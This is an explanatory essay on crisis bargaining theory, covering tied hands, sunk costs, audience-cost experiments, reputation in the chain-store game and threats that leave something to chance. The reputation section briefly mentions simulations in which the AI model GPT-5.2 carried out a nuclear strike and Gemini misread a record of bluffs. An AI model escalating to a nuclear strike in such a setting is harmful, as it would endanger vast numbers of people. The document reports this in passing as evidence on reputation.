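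In a crisis, a signal can show resolve even if resolved and unresolved threateners lose the same amount by sending it, because they gain different amounts from being believed. When the target yields, an unresolved threatener keeps a prize that it would otherwise have given up. A resolved threatener keeps the prize and also avoids a war that it would otherwise have fought. It will therefore accept a larger loss to make the target yield, and at some level of loss only resolved threateners will send the signal.

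### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A state sinks costs when it spends something it cannot get back whatever happens next, usually illustrated by mobilizing troops. A state ties its hands when it makes backing down later more damaging to itself, as when a president promises on television to act. The president suffers that damage only if the other side defies the threat and he then backs down. The damage is called an audience cost, whether it comes from voters or foreign governments.

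Fearon's 1994 article *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* centers on audience costs, the penalty a leader faces at home for backing down. One of its examples is John F. Kennedy's televised speech on the blockade of Cuba in 1962. The article treats a crisis as a contest of nerve in which either government can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. Audience costs grow as the contest goes on, while the loss from conceding the disputed issue stays the same.

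Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, identify two effects of these rising costs. First, a leader who keeps escalating in public accepts a risk that an unresolved leader would avoid, which gives the adversary information about the leader's resolve. Second, a leader who would not have fought over the issue at the outset may come to see retreat as worse than war. If only one side is visibly locked in this way, the other concedes. If both are locked in before either has learned which is more resolved, they fight, possibly over something that neither had thought worth a war.

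Fearon predicted from this that democratic leaders, who answer to voters, should lose more by backing down, so adversaries should find their threats more believable. Democracies should therefore win more crises, with fewer steps of escalation. They should also be more reluctant to probe an adversary with small threats that they plan to drop if they meet resistance.

The 1997 article compares the two kinds of signal in simple games. In equilibrium, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands creates a greater risk of war.

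### How large must the penalty be?

Bluffing was common in the last section's deterrence game, where an unresolved threatener lost 1 if a target challenged its bluff. Raising that penalty to 4 did not reduce bluffing. No penalty would have stopped it, because every target in that game would yield to a threat it fully believed. If only resolved threateners made threats, all targets would yield, so an unresolved threatener could bluff without any risk of being challenged.

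This changes if some targets cannot be deterred because they want the prize enough to fight for it. Let *u* be their share of all targets, *V* what an unresolved threatener gets when the target yields, and *a* what it loses by backing down. Suppose the other targets fully believe the threat. A bluff then brings on average

(1 − *u*)*V* − *ua*,

while silence brings 0. Bluffing stops once *ua* exceeds (1 − *u*)*V*, provided the bluffer would still rather back down than fight. With *V* = 2 and a quarter of targets undeterrable, *a* has to be above 6.

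The next table keeps the other numbers of the game, including the 20 percent chance that the threatener is resolved.

| Penalty for backing down | Unresolved threateners that bluff | Threats that are real | Threats that targets challenge | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 67% | 13% |
| 4 | 75% | 25% | 33% | 7% |
| Above 6 | 0% | 100% | 25% | 5% |

Once the penalty passes 6, only the 60 resolved threateners in 300 crises make threats. Undeterrable targets challenge 15 of them, so there are 15 wars instead of 40, and nobody incurs the penalty. The undeterrable targets discourage bluffing because they would expose a bluffer whom the other targets believed. The fewer of them there are, the larger the penalty has to be to prevent bluffing. If they make up half of all targets, a penalty above 2 is enough, but if they make up a twentieth, it has to exceed 38.

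In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff because they can choose how much to stake. A resolved leader raises the stake until an unresolved one would not match it. But in the worked game the penalty is fixed, and if it is below 6, a resolved threatener cannot distinguish itself from an unresolved one.

A large penalty can also work by a different route, which Sawada and colleagues distinguish carefully in their model. Let *w* be what an unresolved threatener would lose by fighting. If *a* is larger than *w*, it will fight when challenged, because retreat has become the worse choice. Whether it wants to put itself in that position depends on *w*:

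- Suppose *w* is 10. A threat that it is bound to carry out would bring 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 10 = −1, so it stays silent however large the penalty. Threats still reveal who is resolved.
- Suppose *w* is 4 and the penalty is 5. The same threat now brings 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 0.5, so it makes the threat and would carry it out. All 300 threateners do this, and every deterrable target yields. The undeterrable quarter do not, which means 75 wars.

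In the second case no threats are bluffs, but there are five times as many wars as when the penalty only kept states that lacked resolve from making threats. Fearon saw this danger in tying hands. The state does better on average because it keeps the prize three times in four, but when deterrence fails it has to fight for something it would have preferred to give up.

Sinking costs avoids the danger because it leaves the state free to retreat. Suppose a threatener must spend an amount *k* before it threatens, and can then back down at no further cost. A bluff that is believed brings 1.5 − *k*, so bluffing stops once *k* exceeds 1.5. That amount is far smaller than the penalty of 6, but the 60 resolved threateners have to spend it in every crisis, while a penalty above 6 costs them nothing. A state that cannot arrange a heavy enough penalty for its own retreat may still be able to afford the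 smaller sum.

Raising the penalty can even leave a state worse off, if the increase is too small to prevent any bluffs. If the prior chance of resolve is 30 percent instead of 20, every unresolved threatener bluffs and all the deterrable targets yield. Raising the penalty from 1 to 4 then prevents no bluffs and deters no additional targets. But it cuts the average gain from a bluff from 1.25 to 0.5, because undeterrable targets still expose a quarter of the bluffers. Sawada and colleagues also find, in a richer model, that a state that can impose a somewhat larger penalty on itself may end up worse off.

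### Two more ways of paying

A state incurs sunk costs immediately, whatever it does later, while tying its hands imposes a cost only in the future and only if it fails to act. The two signals therefore differ in when the state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on its later conduct. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that these two features can combine in four ways.

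| | Owed whatever the state does | Depends on whether the state carries out its threat |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Paid later | Installment costs | Tied hands |

Installment costs are future payments that a state takes on. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory, construction is a sunk cost, and the guards, maintenance and specialist staff are installments. By Quek's rough estimate, keeping twenty warheads at one European base costs about $260 million a year. Missiles can reach the same targets from elsewhere, so the weapons do little to change how a nuclear war would end, and their value lies largely in what they signal. But a government that can close the base can stop paying, so an adversary has to guess how long the payments will last. The state may need to tie its hands to make continued payment believable. Some installments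 avoid this problem because dismantling what they pay for would cost more than keeping it.

Reducible costs are costs that a state has already paid but can partly recover by carrying out its threat. For example, the chain store in the entry game could buy extra stock that it could sell only in a price war. The store would lose that money if it didn't fight and recover some of it if it did, which makes fighting more attractive. A sunk cost is lost either way, so it doesn't affect the choice between fighting and retreating.

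Most real signals mix these kinds. Mobilizing an army costs money at once, but it also improves the odds of winning, which makes fighting more attractive. Unless the government mobilizes in secret, it creates audience costs as well. Fearon thought pure examples of sunk costs were rare. The distinctions still help in working out which part of a signal an adversary has reason to believe.

### A rule chosen in advance

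In all these cases, the signal has to involve a serious sacrifice or risk, because an unresolved state would otherwise copy it. Sawada and colleagues consider how a state might prevent copying in another way, by adopting a public rule before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. The rule fixes which visible action the state will take if it turns out to be resolved and which if it does not. When a dispute arises, the state learns its own resolve and takes the prescribed action. The target sees the action and decides whether to challenge. The rule binds only the state's signaling, so the state can still fight or back down.

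If the rule holds, the state can give up very little, as long as its action looks different from doing nothing. In one of the paper's numerical examples, an unresolved state values the prize at 0.8 and two thirds of targets can be deterred. Without a rule, a resolved state would have to give up 0.8 × 2/3, or about 0.53, to discourage unresolved states from imitating it. With a rule, it can take the smallest action available and give up 0.1. If 20 states in 100 are resolved, their total loss falls from about 10.7 to 2.

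Now suppose that 80 in 100 states are resolved. Having each of them spend 0.1 would cost 8. Reversing the signal would cost only 2, because resolved states would show their resolve by spending nothing, and the 20 unresolved states would spend 0.1 each. The reversal saves money whenever a state is more likely than not to be resolved. It is bad for unresolved states, which spend money to announce that they will give in, but a state accepts the rule before it knows whether it will be one of them.

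If a state can impose a heavy enough penalty on itself, the rule does no better than tied hands, because the state never incurs that penalty in equilibrium. If the available penalty is too small to stop bluffing, the rule gives the state a higher average payoff, whatever the prior probability that it is resolved, and makes war less likely. Compared with ordinary sunk costs, the rule saves money without changing the risk of war, since resolved and unresolved states send different signals in both cases.

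These results hold only if the state's average payoff rises faster and faster as the target becomes surer of the state's resolve. This happens, for instance, when targets' desire for the prize is spread evenly over a wide range. The condition fails in the worked game, where all deterrable targets are alike. If 80 percent of threateners in that game were resolved, deterrable targets would yield without any signal, and a rule that exposed the other 20 percent would only lead targets to challenge them.

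Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated systems could bind a state to such a rule, and they point to existing practices that resemble one. The American DEFCON system attaches prearranged measures to levels of alert. During the Cuban missile crisis Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, warned that the Soviets would notice at once if American forces relaxed their readiness. He also complained that the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. An algorithm could go further and assess the situation, then expend equipment or ammunition without hurting anyone. (Automating the launch of weapons would be a way of tying hands.)

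The parallel with DEFCON is loose, however. Officials set alert levels mainly in response to danger, while the proposed rule would have to respond to the government's own willingness to fight, which is hard to write into a statute and harder for an outsider to check. The rule would also constrain a government most at the worst moment, in a real crisis, when a government unwilling to fight would have to signal that it is unwilling. A law can oblige an agency to act once someone has certified the state's resolve, but that person has a strong reason to lie. Sawada and colleagues leave the case of a rule that a state can override to future research, and that is probably the relevant case for most governments.

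### Do voters punish empty threats?

How much a state needs such a device depends on whether ordinary audience costs exist and how large they are. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of them. In its surveys, Americans considered hypothetical crises in which a president either stayed out or made a threat and then backed down. Under a wide range of conditions, they rated the president lower if he backed down, and lower still the further he had escalated. Politically active citizens were especially inclined to disapprove. Preliminary evidence suggested that people cared about their country's or leader's reputation abroad.

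The result has held up outside the United States. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States* (Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues, 2024) reports the same experiment, run in early 2023 in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, with about three thousand attentive respondents in each. Leaders who made empty threats lost approval in all seven countries. The effect was largest in Germany and smallest in India, and averaged about half the size of the effect in Tomz's original study. All seven countries are democracies, so the experiment cannot show whether the result holds in non-democracies.

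It is less clear what respondents are punishing. A leader who threatens and then retreats has been both belligerent and inconsistent, while one who stays out has been neither. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) criticizes earlier survey scenarios for not separating different motives. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues therefore ran a second version of their survey that separated belligerence from inconsistency. Belligerence alone had no effect on average. It helped leaders in three countries, hurt them in two and made no clear difference in the other two. Hawks rewarded it and doves punished it. The average penalty for an empty threat therefore seems to come mostly from the inconsistency, but the penalty may be quite different for a leader whose public is hawkish or dovish.

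Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing out or Backing In?*, found that respondents also disapproved of a leader who promised to stay out of a conflict and then went in, though they disapproved more of one who threatened to go in and then stayed out.

Ashworth and Ramsay (2024), in *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, treat punishing a leader who backs down as a policy that voters would choose for its effects on how leaders behave. On that view, voters could be relieved that a leader avoided a war they did not want and still do better by punishing the retreat, because a leader who expects punishment can make believable threats. But voters then have a commitment problem of their own, because once the crisis is over, the prospect of punishment has already had its effect, and the election is also about issues such as taxes and schools.

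### The missing punishments

Historians have found much less evidence of audience costs than survey researchers have. Snyder and Borghard examined crises since 1945, most closely Suez, the Sino-Indian War, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any sign of them. They found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader merely for failing to carry out a public threat. In the few cases where audience costs seemed to matter, the public had been hawkish from the start, so it is hard to tell whether it resented the unfulfilled threat or the soft policy.

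The historian Marc Trachtenberg's 2012 study of a dozen great-power crises also found no evidence of audience costs, according to the encyclopedia entry *Audience cost*.

Snyder and Borghard think leaders seldom tie their hands. They cite research by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing on twentieth-century crises, which found no threat that created a commitment where none had existed. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences". When they issued a clear ultimatum, they had almost always already decided to fight, and some wanted a pretext for war. Vagueness lets a government test an adversary without starting an unnecessary war, and it leaves room for excuses. A leader can claim that the adversary's action was not the kind he had meant, or that a boycott of the Olympics or a larger defense budget is the response he promised.

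Fearon acknowledged in 1997 that leaders often make vaguely threatening statements and then back down, which should not happen in his model. The more often they do this, the less well his result that leaders never bluff describes actual crises. But their vagueness does not show that audience costs are absent, because a leader who expected no penalty for backing down would have no need to be vague.

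The lack of recorded punishments is ambiguous in the same way. Leaders who expect voters to punish an empty threat will avoid making one, so punishment is seen least often where it would be most severe. In 300 plays of the worked game, targets expose 120 bluffs when the penalty is 1, 60 when it is 4, and none when it is above 6. A historian would find no punished bluffs in the last case, although the penalty is then at its most effective. The bluffs that do occur come disproportionately from leaders who expected to get away with them, so their escape from punishment is weak evidence of what other leaders would have suffered.

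Snyder and Borghard are aware of this problem, which the political scientist Kenneth Schultz described in 2001. They accept that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but argue that leaders do so because empty threats are bad policy. Bluffs would be rare whether leaders avoided them for this reason or because they feared audience costs, so counting bluffs cannot show which explanation is right. Records of what leaders said in private are more useful, since a leader who feared audience costs should sometimes have mentioned them. But silence is only weak evidence that a leader did not fear them, because politicians may not want to tell their advisers that they are worried about the next election.

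Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu share the skeptics' doubts about the theory but did not find their historical evidence convincing. In *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, Slantchev (2012) objected that Trachtenberg had tested Fearon's original version of the theory and overlooked nearly two decades of changes to it. He also disputed Trachtenberg's reading of several cases.

Some tests avoid the selection problem by looking for effects of audience costs other than punishment. If audience costs grow as an election approaches, leaders who want to tie their hands should be more likely to do so then. *Presidents on the cycle*, which covers 66 international crises from 1937 to 2006, found that American presidents used hand-tying strategies more often near presidential elections. This fits the theory, but a president seeking votes might talk tough near an election whether or not he wanted an adversary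 to believe him.

In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco instead estimated each country's audience costs by fitting a game of repeated crises to its record of disputes. They found that higher costs encourage a country to start disputes, because it knows that the costs will hold it to its position and push its opponent to back down. This conflicts with Fearon's expectation that accountable governments would probe less. The method infers the costs from behavior by assuming that governments play this game, so the estimates are reliable only if the game describes their behavior well.

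### Do adversaries notice?

An audience cost can support a threat only if the target knows about it. The historical evidence against the theory is strongest on this point. In the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev should in theory have concluded from Kennedy's public speech that the president could not back down without suffering politically at home. But Trachtenberg found that Khrushchev did not take American domestic politics seriously into account, and Snyder and Borghard argue that authoritarian leaders in general do not see the pressure on democratic leaders as the theory requires.

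*Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested this with 1,404 Americans in October 2025. They read about a Country A that objected to an American base in a neighboring country. The versions varied in whether Country A's leader threatened to remove the base by force and whether the country was a democracy or a dictatorship. Participants estimated how likely an attack was, then learned that Country A had done nothing and judged whether its people would approve of how their leader had handled the matter.

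| Effect of making the threat | Democracy | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Share expecting an attack | +21.8 points | +23.7 points |
| Share thinking the leader's people approved, once he had backed down | −27.1 points | −30.0 points |

Overall, an empty threat cut perceived approval by 28.6 points. Participants took the threat seriously and expected foreigners to punish an empty one. But they did not expect a democracy's voters to be harsher than a dictator's subjects, and the small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. The study therefore supports audience costs, but not the advantage Fearon claimed for democracies.

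One caveat is that the participants considered foreign opinion because the survey asked them to, whereas nobody prompted Khrushchev to do so. Another is that a threat may raise the expectation of an attack for reasons unrelated to domestic politics. Takei (2023) compared public and private threats in *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* and found that Americans thought a country more likely to stand firm after either kind. Public threats had a larger effect, as the theory predicts, but only slightly.

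Other research also casts doubt on the idea that democracies are better at signaling resolve. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that backing down can be dangerous for an autocrat too, if members of the elite can act together against the leader and outsiders can see that they might. She found that democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies. Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, adds that vivid displays of public anger in an autocracy draw foreign attention to its threats.

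Targets seem to be worse at reading sunk costs. Takei and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Quek in which resolved players were more likely to pay for a signal, as theory predicts. The signal was therefore informative, but the players who received it did not find the senders' threats any more believable.

Quek's later experiments suggest that sunk costs, installments and tied hands make a threat more credible only when they are high. Low ones did no better than a signal that cost nothing. Only reducible costs helped even when they were low. The worked game predicts a similar pattern for tied hands. In that game, a quarter of threats are real at any penalty above 0 and up to 6, and all threats are real at higher penalties. Receivers who disregard low-cost signals may therefore understand them quite well.

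It is harder to say whether actual audience costs are high enough to make a leader follow through on a threat. Surveys measure a leader's loss of approval, which can't be directly compared with the value of an island or an ally, and no experiment has measured that loss against the gain from a successful bluff. Sawada and colleagues judge that there is good evidence that audience costs exist, but thinner evidence that they are usually large enough to commit a leader. They point readers to Hiroyuki Hoshiro's 2026 review of the theory and Shiping Tang's meta-analysis of the same year. The weapon may matter as well. *Cyber conflict & domestic audience costs* (2026) argues that public enthusiasm for cyber power gives leaders more flexibility in a crisis, which would work against a leader who wants to tie his hands.

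## Does carrying out one threat make the next one believed?

A state sometimes carries out a threat mainly for its effect on later disputes. President Harry Truman justified American intervention in Korea in 1950 by arguing that a failure to respond would invite aggression elsewhere. He was defending what political scientists call a reputation for resolve. *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) defines this as others' beliefs about a state's willingness to risk war. If such reputations exist, a target has reason to believe a threat that would make no sense to carry out in isolation, because carrying it out would protect the threatener's credibility in future disputes. However, game theory at first seemed to rule this out in the case of the chain store.

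### Twenty towns

In the entry game with one town, the chain gets 5 if the competitor stays out, 2 if it accommodates an entrant and 0 if it fights. In Selten's full game, the competitors in twenty towns decide one after another, and each sees what happened in the earlier towns. Fighting looks sensible here, because the chain gives up 2 in one town but gains 3 for every later competitor it frightens off.

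Backward induction removes this advantage. In the last town, the chain has no later entrants to deter, so it will accommodate an entrant there whatever it did in the other nineteen. Fighting in the nineteenth town therefore cannot protect the twentieth, and the chain accommodates in the nineteenth as well. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town, and so on back to the first. All twenty competitors enter, and the chain collects 40. If it could fight two entrants, deter the next fifteen and share the last three towns, it would collect 81.

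On this logic, as *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) notes, a competitor who has watched the chain fight every previous entrant should still be certain that it will not fight the next one. Selten accepted the logic but said that he would fight early if he ran the chain, and that he had met nobody who would do otherwise. He called the gap between theory and plausible behavior "disturbing". He explained it with a theory of limited rationality, in which people can understand the rational solution and still not act on it.

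### A one percent doubt

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) keeps the players rational but assumes that the competitors are unsure of the chain's payoffs. They think there is a small probability *p* that the chain is resolved, meaning that it would rather fight than accommodate. Otherwise it is unresolved and has the payoffs given above. Once an unresolved chain accommodates, every later competitor learns that it is unresolved and enters, so it now has a reason to fight.

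On Kreps and Wilson's scale, a competitor gets 0 by staying out, *b* by entering unopposed and *b* − 1 by entering and facing a fight. The entry game has *b* = 0.5 on this scale. They found that a competitor stays out if

*p* > *b*ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of towns left, including its own.

The reasoning again starts from the last town. An unresolved chain accommodates the competitor there, so the competitor faces a fight with probability *p* and does better by staying out if *p* is above *b*.

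Suppose that two towns are left and *p* is below *b*. If an unresolved chain always fought, the last competitor would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway. If it never fought, a fight would prove that the chain was resolved, so an unresolved chain would gain by fighting. In equilibrium, it fights just often enough that the last competitor, after seeing a fight, believes the chain is resolved with probability exactly *b*. By Bayes' rule, this belief is *p* divided by the overall probability of a fight, so the probability of a fight must be *p*/*b*. The competitor in the second-to-last town stays out if *p*/*b* is above *b*, that is, if *p* is above *b*². The threshold is multiplied by *b* again for each earlier town.

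| Towns left | Chance of resolve needed to keep the competitor out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 6 | 1.6% |
| 7 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

If competitors initially see a 1 percent chance that the chain is resolved, they stay out as long as seven or more towns remain. With twenty towns, even an unresolved chain therefore earns 5 in each of the first fourteen. It earns an average of 2 in each of the other six, for a total of 82 instead of 40.

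Deterrence fails near the end because too few towns are left to justify the cost of a bluff, and the competitors know it. With six towns left, the competitor enters, and the chain fights 32 percent of the time. Almost all of the chains that fight are unresolved. If the chain fights, competitors' estimate of the chance that it is resolved rises from 1 to 3.1 percent. If competitors keep entering, each further fight doubles that figure, until it reaches 50 percent before the last town. An unresolved chain becomes less likely to keep fighting each time, and in the last town it always gives in.

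In the model, carrying out a threat does not always make the next one more credible. If a competitor entered one of the first thirteen towns by mistake, both types of chain would fight, so the fight would leave belief at 1 percent. Fighting would only prevent the collapse in credibility that would follow if the chain accommodated. A fight makes later threats more credible only if a threatener who lacked resolve might have backed down in the same situation.

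Milgrom and Roberts reached similar results from a different assumption about what competitors are unsure of. In their model, competitors suspect the established firm may be following a fixed rule, such as always fighting. Some competitors have such poor alternatives that they enter even when they are sure of a fight, so early fights do occur. The firm will accept larger losses in each fight when more markets remain, but failing to fight even once permanently ends its reputation.

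These results hold only if the chain cares enough about the future. In the example, if it valued the next town's profits at less than 40 percent of the present town's, a chain that lacked resolve would accommodate the first entrant. The results also depend on whether the opponent has a reputation to protect. A competitor who plays only once has little reason to feign resolve. But when the chain faces the same rival repeatedly and each is unsure of the other's resolve, Kreps and Wilson find that both may keep fighting at a loss, each hoping that the other will give in first. Rival states are often in this position.

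Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the observation that every competitor might know that the chain lacks resolve, yet be unsure whether the others know it. The chain may then fight one competitor to appear resolved to the others, so each competitor has reason to stay out.

The results depend heavily on which kind of doubt the theorist assumes. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get almost any behavior by choosing the initial doubt cleverly, and they saw no basis in game theory for choosing one doubt over another. The model therefore shows that a reputation for toughness can be rational, but finding out whether people form one requires observation.

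### Students and sugar refiners

In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) had subjects play the chain-store game over eight periods. Subjects playing weak monopolists, who would have earned more in any single period by accommodating, often fought early entrants. They did so even when the experimenters had not included any strong monopolists for them to imitate, which suggests that players bring their own doubts about whether a monopolist is weak. But the experiment contradicted several of Kreps and Wilson's detailed predictions.

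*The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) used the same payoffs to compare games with four and eight entrants. A third of the defenders were committed, meaning that they earned more by fighting than by backing down. An uncommitted defender earned 300 points if the entrant stayed out, 160 for backing down and 70 for fighting. Fighting therefore earned it 90 points less than backing down, and each entrant it deterred earned it 140 more.

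With eight entrants, the model predicts that uncommitted defenders will fight any of the first three and that those three will stay out. In fact, most of the first entrants came in, and most uncommitted defenders backed down against them. Defenders fought more as they gained experience, but even after playing the eight-entrant game four times, they backed down about half the time against the first entrant. Some explained afterwards that they had simply chosen the option that paid 160.

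Late in the game, many of them made the opposite mistake and kept fighting until the second-to-last period, when too little of the game remained to make protecting a reputation worthwhile. In Jung and colleagues' experiment, half of the inexperienced weak monopolists who had not yet backed down also fought in that period. Tingley and Walter suggest that such late mistakes cost players little and are hard to notice, and that some people dislike looking weak.

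Reputation still had a clear effect. Entrants were significantly more likely to challenge a defender they knew had backed down before. In a follow-up with only one round, uncommitted defenders fought 8 percent of the time, so enjoyment of fighting does not explain most of the fights in the longer games. But the number of rounds had less effect than the theory predicts. Uncommitted defenders were less likely to fight the first of eight entrants than the first of four.

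Jung and colleagues had students choose between two buttons, and Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) think the extreme simplicity of this design severely limits what it can show about real markets. Genesove and Mullin (2006), in *Predation and its rate of return*, studied the American sugar industry from 1887 to 1914. They compared prices with costs and concluded that the dominant refiner had started two price wars to hurt new competitors. The wars strengthened its reputation for being willing to fight, and the clearest benefit was that it could then buy entrants and small rivals for less. But it fought only when this was relatively cheap.

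### The dispute over states

Early deterrence theorists assumed that states build reputations in much the same way. In the strongest version of this view, associated with Schelling, a retreat in Asia would weaken a commitment in Europe.

Historians and political scientists who looked for evidence that carrying out one threat makes the next one believed had trouble finding it. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer drew on psychology to argue that people explain an adversary's unwelcome behavior by its character and its welcome behavior by its circumstances. An adversary that stands firm may therefore seem resolute, but one that backs down does not seem weak, because observers think the situation forced it to. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied the European crises of the 1930s and Soviet-American relations during the Cold War, and found no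 evidence that Nazi leaders or American officials predicted an opponent's behavior from its record of backing down. They looked instead at how strong the opponent was and how much it had at stake.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo object that this evidence doesn't separate interests from reputation. In the formal models, past behavior matters because it changes what observers think the other side cares about. Once leaders have concluded that a rival has little interest in an issue, they may speak only of the rival's interests and never mention the incident that persuaded them. They also probably reached this conclusion before the crisis began, while Press looked mainly at what leaders said during crises.

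Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 illustrates the point. Beforehand, the Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, reasoned from Suez in 1956 and from Rhodesia that Britain would negotiate over a colonial matter and would not fight. A historian who read only what Argentine officials said after the invasion would find them insisting that Britain did not value the islands enough. (They were wrong, since Britain sent a fleet and retook them. A reputation can influence a decision without being a good guide to what will happen.)

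Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo looked for the effects of reputation before crises start, using a dataset of 2,332 militarized incidents between states from 1816 to 2001. They counted a state as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and a good one if it had used force and won. They gave recent events more weight and ignored anything more than ten years old. Because some states that back down pick fights later to restore their image, they counted only disputes that another state had started.

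A state that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years, even after adjusting for how many disputes it had been in. The effect of a good reputation was smaller. A state with no victory in ten years was 50 percent more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before.

These figures are inconclusive. A militarized dispute between any two states is rare in a given year, so doubling the risk can still leave it small. States that yield may also have unrecorded weaknesses that would attract challengers even if they had not yielded. The effect of yielding persisted in a test that compared each pair of states only with itself at other times, but that test controls only for differences between pairs that stay constant. Victories are also harder to interpret, because they show strength as well as resolve.

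Survey experiments can vary past behavior while holding everything else constant. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Yarhi-Milo gave Americans descriptions of countries in a dispute and asked which was more likely to stand firm. Respondents relied heavily on past actions, but also on military capabilities, the stakes and what each country was doing at the time. This is good evidence that people consider past behavior relevant when told about it, but weaker evidence against Press, whose claim is about what leaders under pressure think of for themselves.

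The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo agree that power and interests matter a lot during a crisis and that early theorists exaggerated how far a reputation spreads. The statistical evidence counts against the claim that backing down is harmless, but it doesn't show that preserving a reputation is worth a war.

### A reputation for honesty

Anne Sartori's *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) is about a reputation for honesty rather than resolve. A state that openly says it won't fight over an island, and then doesn't, may look less resolved, but it has told the truth. Under Sartori's theory, this gives others reason to believe the state when it later threatens to fight. Being caught in a bluff damages this reputation.

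A bluff may win the present dispute, but if the target calls it, the state will have less credibility in the next one. This gives states that are unwilling to fight a reason not to bluff even when no voter would punish them, so ordinary diplomatic talk can convey information. Sartori argues that the Americans discounted China's warnings before it entered the Korean War partly because China had earlier threatened to take Taiwan and had not done so. This explanation is compatible with Slantchev's view that China deliberately did little to make its warnings convincing.

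When a government has little at stake in a dispute, it should still stand firm if it wants a reputation for resolve, but if it wants a reputation for honesty, it should concede early and avoid threats it does not mean. Tingley and Walter cite Sartori's finding that governments that had worked to build a reputation for honesty negotiated more effectively with foreign leaders.

An observer can also rely too much on a record of bluffs, as Gemini did before GPT-5.2's nuclear strike in Payne's simulations. A history of empty threats makes the next one less likely to be real, but it is weak evidence about a dispute where the stakes have risen.

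### How often do threats succeed?

Most threats in Todd Sechser's dataset of compellent threats failed, which one might not expect if reputation made threats believable. The dataset contains 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded something of another and threatened force. Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful if the target met the demand without a major use of force. By this measure, threats succeeded about 20 percent of the time when the threatening state had nuclear weapons and about 32 percent when it did not.

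These rates do not measure how well coercion works in general, because the threats states make are not a representative sample. Suppose a powerful state dislikes the policies of 100 others, and 60 of them change course as soon as they learn this. It threatens the remaining 40, and 12 give in. A list of threats would show a success rate of 30 percent, although the powerful state got its way in 72 of the 100 cases. The better its reputation, the more easy cases will be missing from the list, and the more stubborn the remaining targets will be. States also tend not to make threats they expect to fail, which biases the rates upward.

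Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point out that challengers demand more from a state they think will give way. A threatener with a strong reputation can likewise make larger demands, and its targets may then refuse as often as before. Its reputation could therefore bring a large benefit without raising the success rate of its threats.

A threat can fail even when the target believes it. A critic of Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, writing in War on the Rocks, a website on security policy, gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who believed that the United States would act against him and resisted anyway. Complying can be worse for a target than the punishment, and a reputation for carrying out threats doesn't change that.

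### How far a record carries

A reputation is worth protecting only if more disputes will follow, as the one-round experiment shows. The later disputes also have to resemble the earlier one. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a state that had backed down over territory the year before was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge as one that had not done so in ten years. Backing down over other matters had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges, and that effect could have been due to chance. A government that fights over a minor issue to protect a major one may therefore build a reputation that does not carry over to the major issue.

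It is less clear whether a reputation outlasts the leader who earned it. If observers were judging a leader's character, a new leader should start without that reputation. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found instead that states faced similar risks whether or not the leader who had backed down was still in office. But Danielle Lupton argues in *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) that leaders acquire their own reputations, largely through their behavior early in office. Both may be right, since an adversary can learn about a country's lasting interests from one episode and about its president from another. A change of government in the observing state may matter too, because the new government may not interpret an old crisis as its predecessor did.

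Finally, others have to see what the threatener did. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo excluded the states to which a country had yielded, the increase in its risk of being challenged fell from over 100 percent to about 60 percent. Bystanders learn from other states' disputes, but less than the participants do. In Tingley and Walter's experiment, every entrant saw how the defender had responded to each earlier challenge. Governments seldom have such a complete record, and they may disagree about whether an episode was a retreat or a sensible compromise. If a state carries out its threat in secret, a victim that can tell who was responsible may learn from it, but other adversaries will learn nothing.

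## Can risk or automation make a self-destructive threat believable?

A chain store that fights one entrant survives to profit from its reputation, but a state that carries out a nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed rival may not survive, so the prospect of later disputes gives it little reason to act. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling offered a way around this problem, which he called the threat that leaves something to chance. A government that would never choose nuclear war may still do something that makes one more likely, such as sending warships into a confrontation or putting bombers on alert. A false alarm, a misread order or a frightened local commander could then start a war that no leader wanted. For the threat to work, the target only has to believe that the government would accept some risk of war.

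### How much risk is worth running?

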